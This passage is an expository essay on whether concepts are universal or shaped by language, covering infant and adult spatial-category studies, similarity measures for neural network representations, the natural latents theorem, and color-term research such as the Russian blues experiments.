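# Are Learned Concepts Universal or Shaped by Language and Culture?

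## Two views of where categories come from, and how agreement is measured

A category is a set of things that a person, an animal or a machine treats as alike. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have long disagreed about where categories come from. Some think the structure of the world leads every capable learner to much the same categories, while others think categories vary with the learner's native language and culture. The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers.

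Korean and English categorize placement differently. An English speaker puts an apple *in* a bowl and a cork *in* a bottle. Korean has no word that matches this "in". A Korean speaker uses the verb *nehta* for the loose placement and *kkita* for the tight one. *Kkita* also covers pushing a ring tightly onto a pole, where an English speaker would use "on". Suppose one learner hears only Korean and another only English. On the first view, both should end up distinguishing tight from loose fits, because objects that fit tightly behave differently from objects that fit loosely. On the second view, the Korean learner should have two categories where the English learner has one.

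In *Understanding spatial relations*, McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003) showed infants of 9 to 14 months films of objects going into containers, either all tightly or all loosely. They then timed how long each infant looked at a new example of the same relation and at an example of the other. Infants from both English-speaking and Korean-speaking homes looked longer at the familiar relation, so both groups told the two apart, though only 12 infants came from Korean-speaking homes. Adults differed by language. When shown four placements and asked which was the odd one out, 16 of 20 Korean speakers chose by how tightly the objects fit, compared with 12 of 32 English speakers, of whom 8 would be expected to do so by guessing.

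Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, found the same sensitivity in five-month-olds from English-speaking homes, and concluded that languages attach to "universal, pre-existing representations". *'Tight-fitting' vs. 'Loose-fitting' as a visual primitive for event perception* found that English-speaking adults retain this sensitivity, noticing a change from one kind of fit to the other much more readily than a change within one kind. The adults therefore differed in what they attended to unprompted. There is also some doubt about what the Korean category is. Chang, Choi and Ko (2015), in *Why loose rings can be tight*, point out that most of this research assumes an abstract visual cue behind the Korean verbs, while linguistic studies of Korean suggest that the verbs go with particular objects.

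### The universalist and the relativist view

Some current versions of the universalist view come from research on AI. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that a wide variety of learners should arrive at approximately the same high-level concepts, because the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description of the system. A theorem about "natural latents" makes part of this argument exact. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different data with different objectives.

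The remaining version comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits (groups of connected features) form across models and tasks, which they called "universality". They described the claim as speculative and noted that, of three claims made about cells in 1839, the last turned out to be badly wrong. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later found that the algorithms and types of components in language models tend to recur across model sizes.

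How much universalists need to claim is disputed. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, that some compact summaries of the world serve many purposes, from a "unique" one, that each phenomenon has just one natural summary. The commenter thought the existence of rival schools in science was evidence against uniqueness. The reply in defence of the hypothesis was that natural abstractions are roughly discrete and that no mind needs to use all of them. On this view, people on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow, but two people who do form it will not have slightly different versions of it. This makes the hypothesis compatible with a good deal of variety between languages, but also harder to refute, since an English speaker who ignores tightness of fit merely leaves one abstraction unused.

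The relativist view is called linguistic relativity, and its best-known advocate was the amateur linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Casasanto (2016), in *Linguistic relativity*, notes that Whorf never stated a single hypothesis. According to the strong form, linguistic determinism, language fixes the basic categories of thought and can even overwrite distinctions that people could draw before they learned to speak. According to the weak form, language only influences thought. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, consider this division too coarse, and they sort the proposals into seven kinds and weigh the evidence for each.

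| Proposed effect | Claim | Some of the evidence | Verdict of Wolff and Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language as language-of-thought | People think in the words of their language | People notice that "Kids make nutritious snacks" has two meanings, so thought is finer than words | Against |
| Linguistic determinism | Language fixes the basic categories of thought | Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named pictures of containers very differently but judged their similarity much alike | Against |
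| Thinking for speaking | People attend to what their language requires just before they talk | Greek speakers about to describe a moving figure looked more at its path than English speakers did | For |
| Language as meddler | Silent words compete with nonverbal thinking | Viewers of the same films who had no need to speak still shifted their gaze, near the end, to what their verbs usually omit | For |
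| Language as augmenter | Words make some kinds of thinking possible | Speakers of Pirahã, a Brazilian language without exact number words, could not reliably match a row of nuts with as many batteries | For |
| Language as spotlight | Long use of a language directs attention | English speakers tended to group a ceramic lemon squeezer with a wooden one, Japanese and Yucatec Maya speakers with bits of ceramic | For |
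| Language as inducer | Using language sets off a schematic way of thinking | After writing descriptions of photographs, people reacted as if gravity acted on an object whose support had vanished | For |

Critics have long objected that such experiments are circular, because participants may silently name what they see, and a difference in naming is then mistaken for a difference in thought. Casasanto describes a design that avoids this problem. English speakers usually talk of a *long* time, and Greek speakers of *much* time. Both groups watched lines grow across a screen, or containers fill, and then reproduced how long the event had lasted. English speakers overestimated the duration of lines that grew longer, but the fullness of a container hardly affected their estimates. Greek speakers showed the reverse. The experimenters had paired each of nine durations with each of nine sizes, so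 size carried no information about time, and silently calling a duration "long" could only have worked against the effect. After about 20 minutes of practice with Greek-like phrases, English speakers were statistically indistinguishable from Greek speakers on the container task. Infants, however, appear to link duration with both length and size before they speak. Here, as with tight and loose fit, language seems to strengthen one of the options that infants share.

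Language is also hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes two communities. Barsalou (2023), in *Implications of Grounded Cognition for Conceptual Processing Across Cultures*, treats language as a more direct influence on concepts than culture (tools, institutions, surroundings, daily activities), which shapes both language and thought. Belgium allows a partial separation, because its French and Dutch speakers share nearly the same culture. In one experiment that Wolff and Holmes review, the two groups named storage containers differently but gave similar judgments of how alike the containers were.

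### Measuring agreement

How people name things can thus differ from how they judge similarity, and research on neural networks mostly compares the counterpart of similarity judgments. A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, or vector, called its *representation* of the input. Researchers compare the *similarity structure* of two networks, meaning which items each network places close together and which far apart. Comparing the lists entry by entry is pointless because the individual numbers have no common meaning across networks and the lists may differ in length.

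A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to one describable property of the input. Olah and colleagues define a direction as a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Single neurons often respond to too many different things to count as features. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One attempt to separate these mixtures uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary.

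A small invented example shows how the *mutual nearest-neighbor score* works. Two learners represent each of five scenes by a single number. Learner E gives most weight to the difference between "in" and "on", and Learner K to the difference between tight and loose.

| Scene | Position for E | Nearest scene for E | Position for K | Nearest scene for K | Same neighbor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole | 0 | book | 0 | book | yes |
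| Book in a fitted cover | 1 | peg | 1 | peg | yes |
| Apple in a bowl | 3 | book | 7 | cup | no |
| Ring on a pole | 7 | cup | 3 | book | no |
| Cup on a table | 9 | ring | 9 | apple | no |

Both learners have the same nearest neighbor for two of the five scenes, the peg and the book, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Those two scenes are alike on both distinctions. The learners disagree about the other three, where the two distinctions group the scenes differently.

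To judge whether 0.4 is high, we can scramble the pairing, so that E's apple might go with K's cup, E's cup with K's peg, and so on. The average score over all 120 possible pairings, called the *shuffled baseline*, is 0.25, because each scene has four possible neighbors and a random pairing matches the right one a quarter of the time. The true pairing scores above this baseline, but 44 of the 120 pairings score 0.4 or more, and swapping K's ring and apple produces a perfect 1. Five items are therefore far too few to tell whether 0.4 is high.

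The number of neighbors also matters. With the two nearest scenes instead of one, the peg and the book each share one neighbor out of two, the cup shares both, and the apple and the ring share none. The score is again 0.4, but the baseline rises to 0.5, so the score is now below chance. In general, if S₁(i) and S₂(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbors of item i for the two learners, the score is the average over all items of |S₁(i) ∩ S₂(i)| / k, and the baseline for n items is k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues compare image models with k = 10 and 1,000 images, so their baseline is about 0.01, and a score that looks small can still be far above chance.

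Two other measures compare learners using the similarities between all pairs of items. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) puts each learner's similarities in a table, subtracts averages, and computes CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), where K and L are the two centered tables and HSIC is, up to a constant, the sum of the products of their matching entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. *Representational similarity analysis* correlates the two learners' similarities across all pairs, often by rank.

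How much models appear to agree can depend on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend toward alignment, even among models that handle the same kind of input. They then compared nearest neighbors instead, arguing that the precise similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable, but it narrows the finding, because two models can agree about which things are most similar and still arrange the large groups differently.

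A network may also contain a distinction that its later layers never use. Researchers can't detect this with similarity scores, but they can by intervening on the network. In *activation patching*, they replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run or model and check whether the output changes. In *steering*, they add a chosen vector to the internal state to change the output in a particular way. If a model has a direction for tightness of fit, adding it while the model describes an apple in a bowl in Korean should shift the choice of verb from *nehta* toward *kkita*. If nothing changes, the model may encode tightness without relying on it, or the researchers may have picked the wrong direction.

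### Four explanations of agreement

Two learners may agree because they live in the same world. Tight-fitting and loose-fitting objects behave differently no matter who is watching, and Hespos and Spelke connect the infants' sensitivity to this difference with an understanding of object mechanics that non-human animals also have.

Similarity among the learners is a second possible cause, and it fits that evidence just as well. All human infants have much the same brain, and other animals have related ones. Neural networks also resemble one another. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Finding the same algorithms in models of different sizes doesn't rule out this cause, because learners can differ in ways other than size.

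Shared training data is the most serious alternative explanation for agreement between present-day AI models. If two models learn from overlapping text and images, mostly in English, they may agree because they have absorbed the same habits of description. The commenter on natural abstractions anticipated this, arguing that training a system to predict the English caption under a picture pushes it to represent the picture in English terms. The commenter was optimistic about this because people would recognize the resulting concepts. But it is a confound when testing whether the world forces the agreement. A shuffled baseline does not remove it, because models that learned the same habits from shared data would also score far above chance.

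Finally, the agreement may come from labels that the researchers supplied. In the Korean odd-one-out task, two adults chose the object that someone had inserted with a vertical motion, for which Korean has another verb, *kkocta*. McDonough and colleagues call this a correct description, "just not the one we were looking for". The same problem can arise in work on neural networks when a method can attach only names from a fixed list, its *concept vocabulary*. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, apparently as a clue to the edges of objects. They had not anticipated such a feature, so a list drawn up beforehand would probably have omitted it. A comparison based on that list would then have missed this similarity between two networks that both had these neurons.

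## A theorem on when two learners must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis rests partly on mathematical proof. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth claimed that a short summary of a physical system is enough to predict its effects on distant things, that a wide variety of learners converge on these summaries, and that the summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. For instance, the temperature, pressure and volume of a tank of gas are enough to predict how it will affect the rest of an engine, and the hypothesis implies that most capable learners would end up using those quantities. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, limit the claim about human concepts to "most" of them.

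Short summaries suffice because noise destroys most details before they travel far. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the motion of each hair on the cat never affects the mouse in a way it could predict. The paper also includes a full proof of Wentworth's early "telephone theorem", which concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can never grow from link to link or fall below zero, so it has to level off, and the best summary of what remains settles down too. But the theorem describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain, and most useful concepts apply at some middle distance. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another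 galaxy.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the infinite chain with two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and two agents, Alice and Bob. The agents' probabilistic models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a *latent*, a variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂ and that the agent usually cannot observe directly. Alice's latent is A and Bob's is B. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when Alice can be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, A is a function of B, so that anyone who knew B could work out A.

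Two learners can make identical predictions and still have different concepts. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two neighboring towns, and the towns have the same weather nine days out of ten. Alice treats the first town's weather as the latent cause of the second's, and Bob does the reverse. Their models give the same probability to every combination of weather, but their latents differ on one day in ten. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general problem that two theories can agree on everything testable and have quite different contents.

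The theorem uses two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. For A this means P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A). The set-up requires it of both agents' latents, because a latent that fails it has not fully explained the connection.
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to recover the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

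Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. In the rain example, Alice's latent satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because anyone who guesses the first town's weather from the second's will be wrong one day in ten.

If A is a natural latent, then A is a function of B. When the conditions hold exactly, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal A, so they always equal each other. Bob's latent B satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies, so A cannot vary once B is fixed.

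The argument uses only the redundancy of A and the mediation of B, so two results follow. A natural latent is a function of every latent that satisfies mediation, so it is the smallest complete explanation of the connection (*minimality*). Every variable that satisfies redundancy is a function of the natural latent, so the natural latent is the largest quantity that both parts reveal (*maximality*). If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how they label the values.

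The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, A must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. So in this set-up, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem also covers the practical case, where the conditions hold only approximately. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If B falls short of mediation by ε_med bits and A falls short of redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

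Wentworth and Lorell work this out for Carol, who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She does not know the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. B is the bias. Given the bias, the flips are independent of one another, so B satisfies mediation exactly and ε_med = 0. A is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

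The approximation error comes from redundancy. The first batch determines its own majority, but the second batch may have a different one. Averaged over all possible coins, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible values, and 6% of one bit is 0.06 bits. The theorem then gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, so keeping them separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

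The majority is close to redundant, but it is far from being a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't convey that. By a normal approximation, Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of those remain after accounting for the majority. If she instead reports which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the bias falls in, only about 1 bit remains, but the redundancy error rises to about 0.44 bits because the batches can now disagree near nine boundaries instead of one. Finer divisions improve mediation but worsen redundancy. Ten and eleven divisions are about equally good compromises, and nothing in the example favors either.

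An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of some quantity that each of them determines with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is rare and that the interesting cases are approximate.

### Temperature, tree, cousin and politeness

Temperature fits the theorem's conditions best. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any chunk large enough to hold very many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Chunks that are far apart are nearly independent once the temperature is given, because the chaotic motion of the molecules erases everything else the chunks had in common. The theorem permits differences like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ only in how they label the values. Redundancy still depends on how the gas is divided into parts. Temperature is not redundant across individual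 molecules, because a single molecule's speed gives little information about the average. A room with a stove at one end also has no single redundant temperature.

For the concept "tree", it is unclear which parts to compare. Every living cell of an oak contains nearly the same DNA, so the DNA is highly redundant across the oak's parts. But it identifies a particular oak, or at most oaks, and plants with trunks do not form a single line of descent. The better candidate is the statistics of trees as a group, such as their typical height and hardness. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth defends the hypothesis this way, arguing that the members of a cluster are independent of one another given the cluster's statistics. Half of a large sample of trees would give much the same statistics as the other half, just as Carol's two batches give much the same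 bias. However, someone first has to decide which plants belong in the sample. A commenter on another post, *Natural Latents*, objected that the method starts from "dogs are things" and works backwards, whereas the theory of heat began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at its abstractions.

The theorem gives English and Mandarin speakers reason to share a concept of the family tree, but not to sort cousins into the same categories. Birth registers and relatives' memories all record who is whose child, so the family tree is close to a natural latent across those sources. "Cousin" is a function of the family tree, so it is redundant too. But it fails mediation in the same way as Carol's majority, because two registers that agree that two people are cousins will also agree on which parents connect them. Mandarin has one term for the children of a father's brother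 and another for other cousins, and those categories are also redundant and fail mediation.

Jenner and colleagues had made this point about the earlier mathematics, which defines all of the redundant information at once and leaves open how to split it. Any small patch of a gear reveals both its temperature and its speed of rotation, and therefore any weighted sum of the two, and nothing in the mathematics makes that sum unnatural. The 2025 theorem does not change this, since it treats two latents as equivalent whenever each can be computed from the other. Yet the hypothesis needs natural concepts to be separate and few. Wentworth again argues for this by analogy with clustering. If points form six clumps, different algorithms will draw slightly different boundaries, but they will find six clusters, or perhaps three or two, and not a continuous range of groupings in between. Even if he is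 right, the same points have several natural groupings, and two languages could use different ones.

It is unclear whether the theorem applies to politeness at all. Korean verb endings mark the speaker's relationship to the listener, so almost any two sentences in a Korean conversation reveal the same level of formality, which should make formality close to redundant within that conversation. An English conversation gives fewer and weaker signs. But the theorem concerns agents who make the same predictions about the same observations, and a Korean speaker and an English speaker who each know only their own community are predicting different things.

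A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* expected trouble with "justice" for a related reason. An observer can recover a concept from the world only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, and justice also depends on human social instincts, which have a long and accidental evolutionary history. The commenter added, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere. Politeness may qualify, since people who care about it act on it, and an outsider would need the concept to predict their behavior. But then culture has made part of the structure on which learners converge, and their convergence would no longer be evidence against relativism.

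### Objections to the research program

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Jenner and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If we describe the system by the two positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If we describe it by the center of mass and the distance between the particles, only the center reveals the side, so the side is not redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, which seems reasonable for gases and gears. It is less helpful for kinship or manners, where it is hard to say which division is the right one.

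The theorem also considers what information is present but ignores the effort of extracting it. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so each is a function of the other, but nobody who holds only the scrambled version can read it. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described a human case that looks similar. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both methods describe the same sea, so a translation presumably exists, but each side found the other's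 concepts very hard to understand.

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a different objection, concluding that learners converge because they resemble one another. In its example, a player moves a cursor around a board of 36 black or white pixels and flips them one at a time. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores for black pixels in the middle and white ones around the rim. If both must keep their programs short, the first will develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". The players see the same board and have the same abilities, and differ only in their goals.

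In the discussion that followed, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that one of the clearest ways to falsify it would be to show that learners with different goals do not converge. But the defender restricted the claim to learners whose goals and surroundings reward fairly general abilities, and who acquire those abilities. On this view, less capable learners would use fewer concepts from the same natural set. Human eyes cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but people formed concepts of both once their science was advanced enough. The pixel game does not reward such general abilities, so it may not count against the hypothesis. Still, the natural latent theorem does not help explain the players' categories in that game. If the starting board is random, with each pixel independent of the others, the top half gives no information about the bottom half, so there is no shared information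 for a natural latent to capture, and both players' categories come entirely from their goals.

The theorem's largest gap is that it doesn't show that learners will come to use natural latents. Jenner and colleagues noted in their review that the program had no such result and few experiments. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity should favor the smallest variable that connects its observations, and that a system that must cope with unreliable inputs should favor information that many inputs repeat. Natural latents have both properties. The argument is plausible but supports only a tendency. The theorem's guarantee covers only the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's once she has a natural one.

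Wentworth and Lorell cite babies as evidence that convergence happens, since babies learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must have narrowed down its possible meanings beforehand. They also cite features in neural networks that people can interpret, and the similarities between networks that Huh and colleagues reported. But babies share a human brain, and many of the networks share training data, so neither kind of evidence shows that the world, rather than these shared factors, causes the convergence.

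### Concepts and words

Differences between languages look like the most direct evidence against the hypothesis. *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay GPT-4 generated with feedback from Chris Leong, uses them to argue against it. The essay builds on Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from their use in social practices, which he called language games. It concludes that because these practices differ between cultures and change over time, there is no fixed set of abstractions on which all minds should converge. For example, "success" means wealth and career in some societies and community involvement in others.

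Wentworth answered in the comments that words and concepts have no stable one-to-one match, since the same word can refer to different natural abstractions in different contexts. He wrote that asking what people attach words to is a useful way to look for natural abstractions, but that the hypothesis is "ultimately about concepts, not words".

The distinction is sound. English and Mandarin speakers can know the same facts about a family and still name different groups within it. French and Dutch speakers in Belgium name containers differently but judge their similarity alike, which also fits the reply. So a difference in vocabulary does not refute the hypothesis, and a shared vocabulary does not support it, even when a language model and its users both say "tree". A test has to identify concepts without relying on words. The nonverbal duration task does this, and English and Greek speakers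 differed on it, which the reply does not explain.

It also doesn't settle how far use determines concepts. A commenter responded to Wentworth that Wittgenstein could grant the distinction and still hold that people's practices influence which concepts they form. Wentworth's view allows some such influence, because he holds that needs and values affect which natural concepts a mind selects, though not which ones are available. But if the available set is large, and family trees and gears can be divided in many equally natural ways, that set could contain most of the variation that interests relativists.

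Some participants in the discussion wanted to exempt morality from the hypothesis. One thought it probably held for most concepts but failed for values, since there might be infinitely many valid moralities. Another replied that people could share the concepts they use to express norms and still choose different norms. A third expected a weak version of the hypothesis to be true, because almost anything that persists has to model the world in ways that help it survive. This commenter considered it an empirical question how far this goes, and thought nobody could answer it well yet because there were too few learners that human purposes had not influenced.

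## Color words in human languages and in language models

Researchers can separate concepts from words more cleanly for color than for kinship or manners, because they can measure a color without naming it. They use a *perceptual color space*, a three-dimensional map on which colors that look alike to people lie close together. Its dimensions are roughly hue, lightness and saturation (vividness). Colors blend gradually across the map, with no visible line between blue and green, but each language's color words divide it into categories. Universalists and relativists disagree about how freely languages can divide the map, and about whether the divisions affect how speakers see colors as well as how they describe them.

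### Berlin and Kay's sequence

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay argued that languages draw on a common stock of color categories and add them in a fairly fixed order. They worked with speakers of 20 languages in the San Francisco Bay Area and used published sources for others. *Modeling Color Terminology Across Thousands of Languages* (McCarthy, Wu et al., 2019) lists the four conditions a term had to meet to count as *basic*. It must be a single word, which excludes "light blue". It must not fall under a broader color word, as "lavender" falls under "purple". It must apply to things in general, which excludes "blond". Nearly all speakers must know it and use it for much the same colors. English has eleven such terms: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray.

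According to Berlin and Kay, a language with only two terms uses one for light and warm colors and the other for dark and cool ones. The third term is always red. Green and yellow follow, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and gray.

Much of the criticism concerned the four conditions. Crawford found them hard for fieldworkers to apply and partly subjective. Lucy thought they served mainly to throw out words after an interviewer had collected too many. Wierzbicka argued that some societies may not have the Western idea of color as hue, in which case searching for their basic color terms imposes a foreign concept on them. The sample is also questionable, since people living around San Francisco had probably learned some English.

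McCarthy and colleagues tested the proposal on dictionaries covering 2,491 languages and dialects. They translated the 11 English basic terms and 80 less basic ones into each language and back, and scored every color on 14 measures, such as how often languages name it with a compound word. No single measure separated the basic terms from the rest, but the average of the measures ranked the basic term higher in about 98% of pairs of one basic and one secondary term. The resulting ranking was close to Berlin and Kay's order.

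This supports the sequence, but the method started from English, so a color category with no English name could not appear in the data. The same dictionaries lend some support to Wierzbicka's objection. The most common English translation of the words for green, after "green", was "unripe", and the words for black often meant "dark" or "dirty". In Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, many color words, even those for black and white, have a suffix that means "color", so Nahuatl has no basic color terms under a strict reading of the conditions.

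Fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed the same 330 colored chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with about 25 speakers for most languages, and asked them to name the color of each chip. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, found the center of each color word's range on a perceptual map of color and tested whether the centers from different languages clustered. For comparison, they rotated each language's set of centers around the hue circle by a random amount, which preserved the spacing within a language but removed any systematic alignment between languages. The real centers clustered more tightly than the rotated ones. They were also closer than chance would predict to the centers from Berlin and Kay's original 20 languages.

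That is strong evidence that languages do not divide colors arbitrarily, but it concerns only the centers of color categories. Two languages can both have a word centered on a strong blue while only one has a separate word for pale blue. The survey also had people name colored chips, so a word that mainly means "unripe" would have gone into the data as a word for green.

### Russian blues

Russian is the best-known case of an extra color boundary. It has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Berlin and Kay noted that this might give Russian a twelfth basic color term. Greek, Italian, Turkish, Japanese and Thai also have two basic terms for blue.

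Early experiments on color and language mostly tested memory. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (2016) describes the typical task, in which people see a color briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the border between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when it straddles a border between Berinmo color words. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought such results banal, because a person who remembers both an image and a word has two chances to answer correctly.

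Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a task to meet this objection. Three blue squares appeared together, and participants pressed a key to indicate which of the two lower squares was identical to the upper one. The task had a correct answer, and it required almost no memory because the squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The experimenters measured how quickly participants responded. The blues came from a series of 20 shades. The wrong square was two steps away from the right one in "near" trials and four steps away in "far" trials. Afterwards, Russian speakers sorted all 20 shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers sorted them into light blue and dark blue. The experimenters used each person's own border to identify the trials in which the two shades fell on opposite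 sides of it.

The experiment included 26 Russian and 24 English speakers from around Boston, and the analysis kept 21 of each. Each person did the task in three conditions: with no second task, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering which four squares of a grid were black. If Russian speakers use their color words during the task, rehearsing the number should disrupt their performance and remembering the grid should not. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the near trials.

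| Second task | Russian speakers, across the border | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the border | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing a number | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Without a second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two shades had different Russian names. Memorizing a grid pattern barely reduced this advantage, but memorizing a number removed it. English speakers never showed this advantage, although they put the border between light and dark blue in almost the same place as the Russian speakers. When the two shades were further apart, the border made no difference to either group.

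The Russian speakers' advantage therefore seems to come from words they use during the task. If years of speaking Russian had permanently tuned their vision, rehearsing a number should not have removed the advantage. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (2013) allows that this use of words may be spontaneous and unspoken rather than deliberate.

The statistical evidence was weaker than the study's fame suggests. The p-value was 0.036 for the key comparison between the two groups and 0.049 for the interaction showing that the effect was confined to near trials. Without a second task, Russian speakers also made more errors on near trials that crossed the border, answering 87% correctly compared with 93% for the others, so they may have traded accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this could not explain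 the result.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, offered another explanation. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and difficulty slows people more if they are already slow. The Russian speakers in Boston were about 150 milliseconds slower overall. The trials that did not cross the border included the darkest pairs, so those trials could have been slow for reasons unrelated to words. The original experiment had only four trials for each pair of colors, too few to check this explanation.

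When Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with more trials, they found no speed advantage at the border between the two Russian blues, though Russian speakers did show one at the border between *goluboy* and green. The border between the blues was also less stable than the border with green, which did not move. People shifted the border between the blues toward the light end when they saw more light shades and toward the dark end when they saw more dark ones. Russian speakers did switch from one blue to the other more sharply than English speakers switched from light to dark blue, so the distinction affects naming even if it does not speed up perception.

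This weakens the original finding considerably but leaves part of it unexplained. If dark shades caused the difference, it should also have appeared while people rehearsed numbers, but it did not. Martinovic and colleagues compared Russian and English speakers only when they had no second task. Other evidence on interference is also mixed. In *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019) found that memorizing color words reduced an advantage for colors with different names, but memorizing eight digits did not affect it.

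Studies of other languages suggest that any effect of color words is limited to certain tasks. Korean has color terms that English lacks, and *Language and Color Perception* (2019) reports that only Korean speakers showed an advantage at the borders between them, though the two groups did not differ in the smallest color difference they could detect. Greek speakers, whose language has two blues, produced a larger brain response than English speakers when a shade unexpectedly changed from one blue to the other. These results are consistent with language influencing how people process colors they can already tell apart, but they give no reason to think that a Russian speaker sees a shade that an English speaker cannot.

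A simulation shows one way words might have this influence. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) built a network modeled on 12 areas of the human brain, with connections that strengthen when cells are active together. They exposed it to two blues and two greens, then made two copies. One learned a single label for both blues, as in English, and the other learned a label for each, as in Russian. Afterwards, light and dark blue produced similar activity in the English copy and more distinct activity in the Russian one. The result shows that labels can make two overlapping categories more distinct. But the researchers chose how much the blues overlapped to begin with, and we can't infer from a model designed to link words to percepts how strong the effect is in people.

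### Simplicity against precision

Languages have similar color categories but different numbers of them, and both facts follow if color vocabularies are efficient. When a speaker names a color, the listener has to work out roughly which color the speaker saw. Having more words with narrower meanings lets the listener guess more precisely, but makes the vocabulary harder to learn and use.

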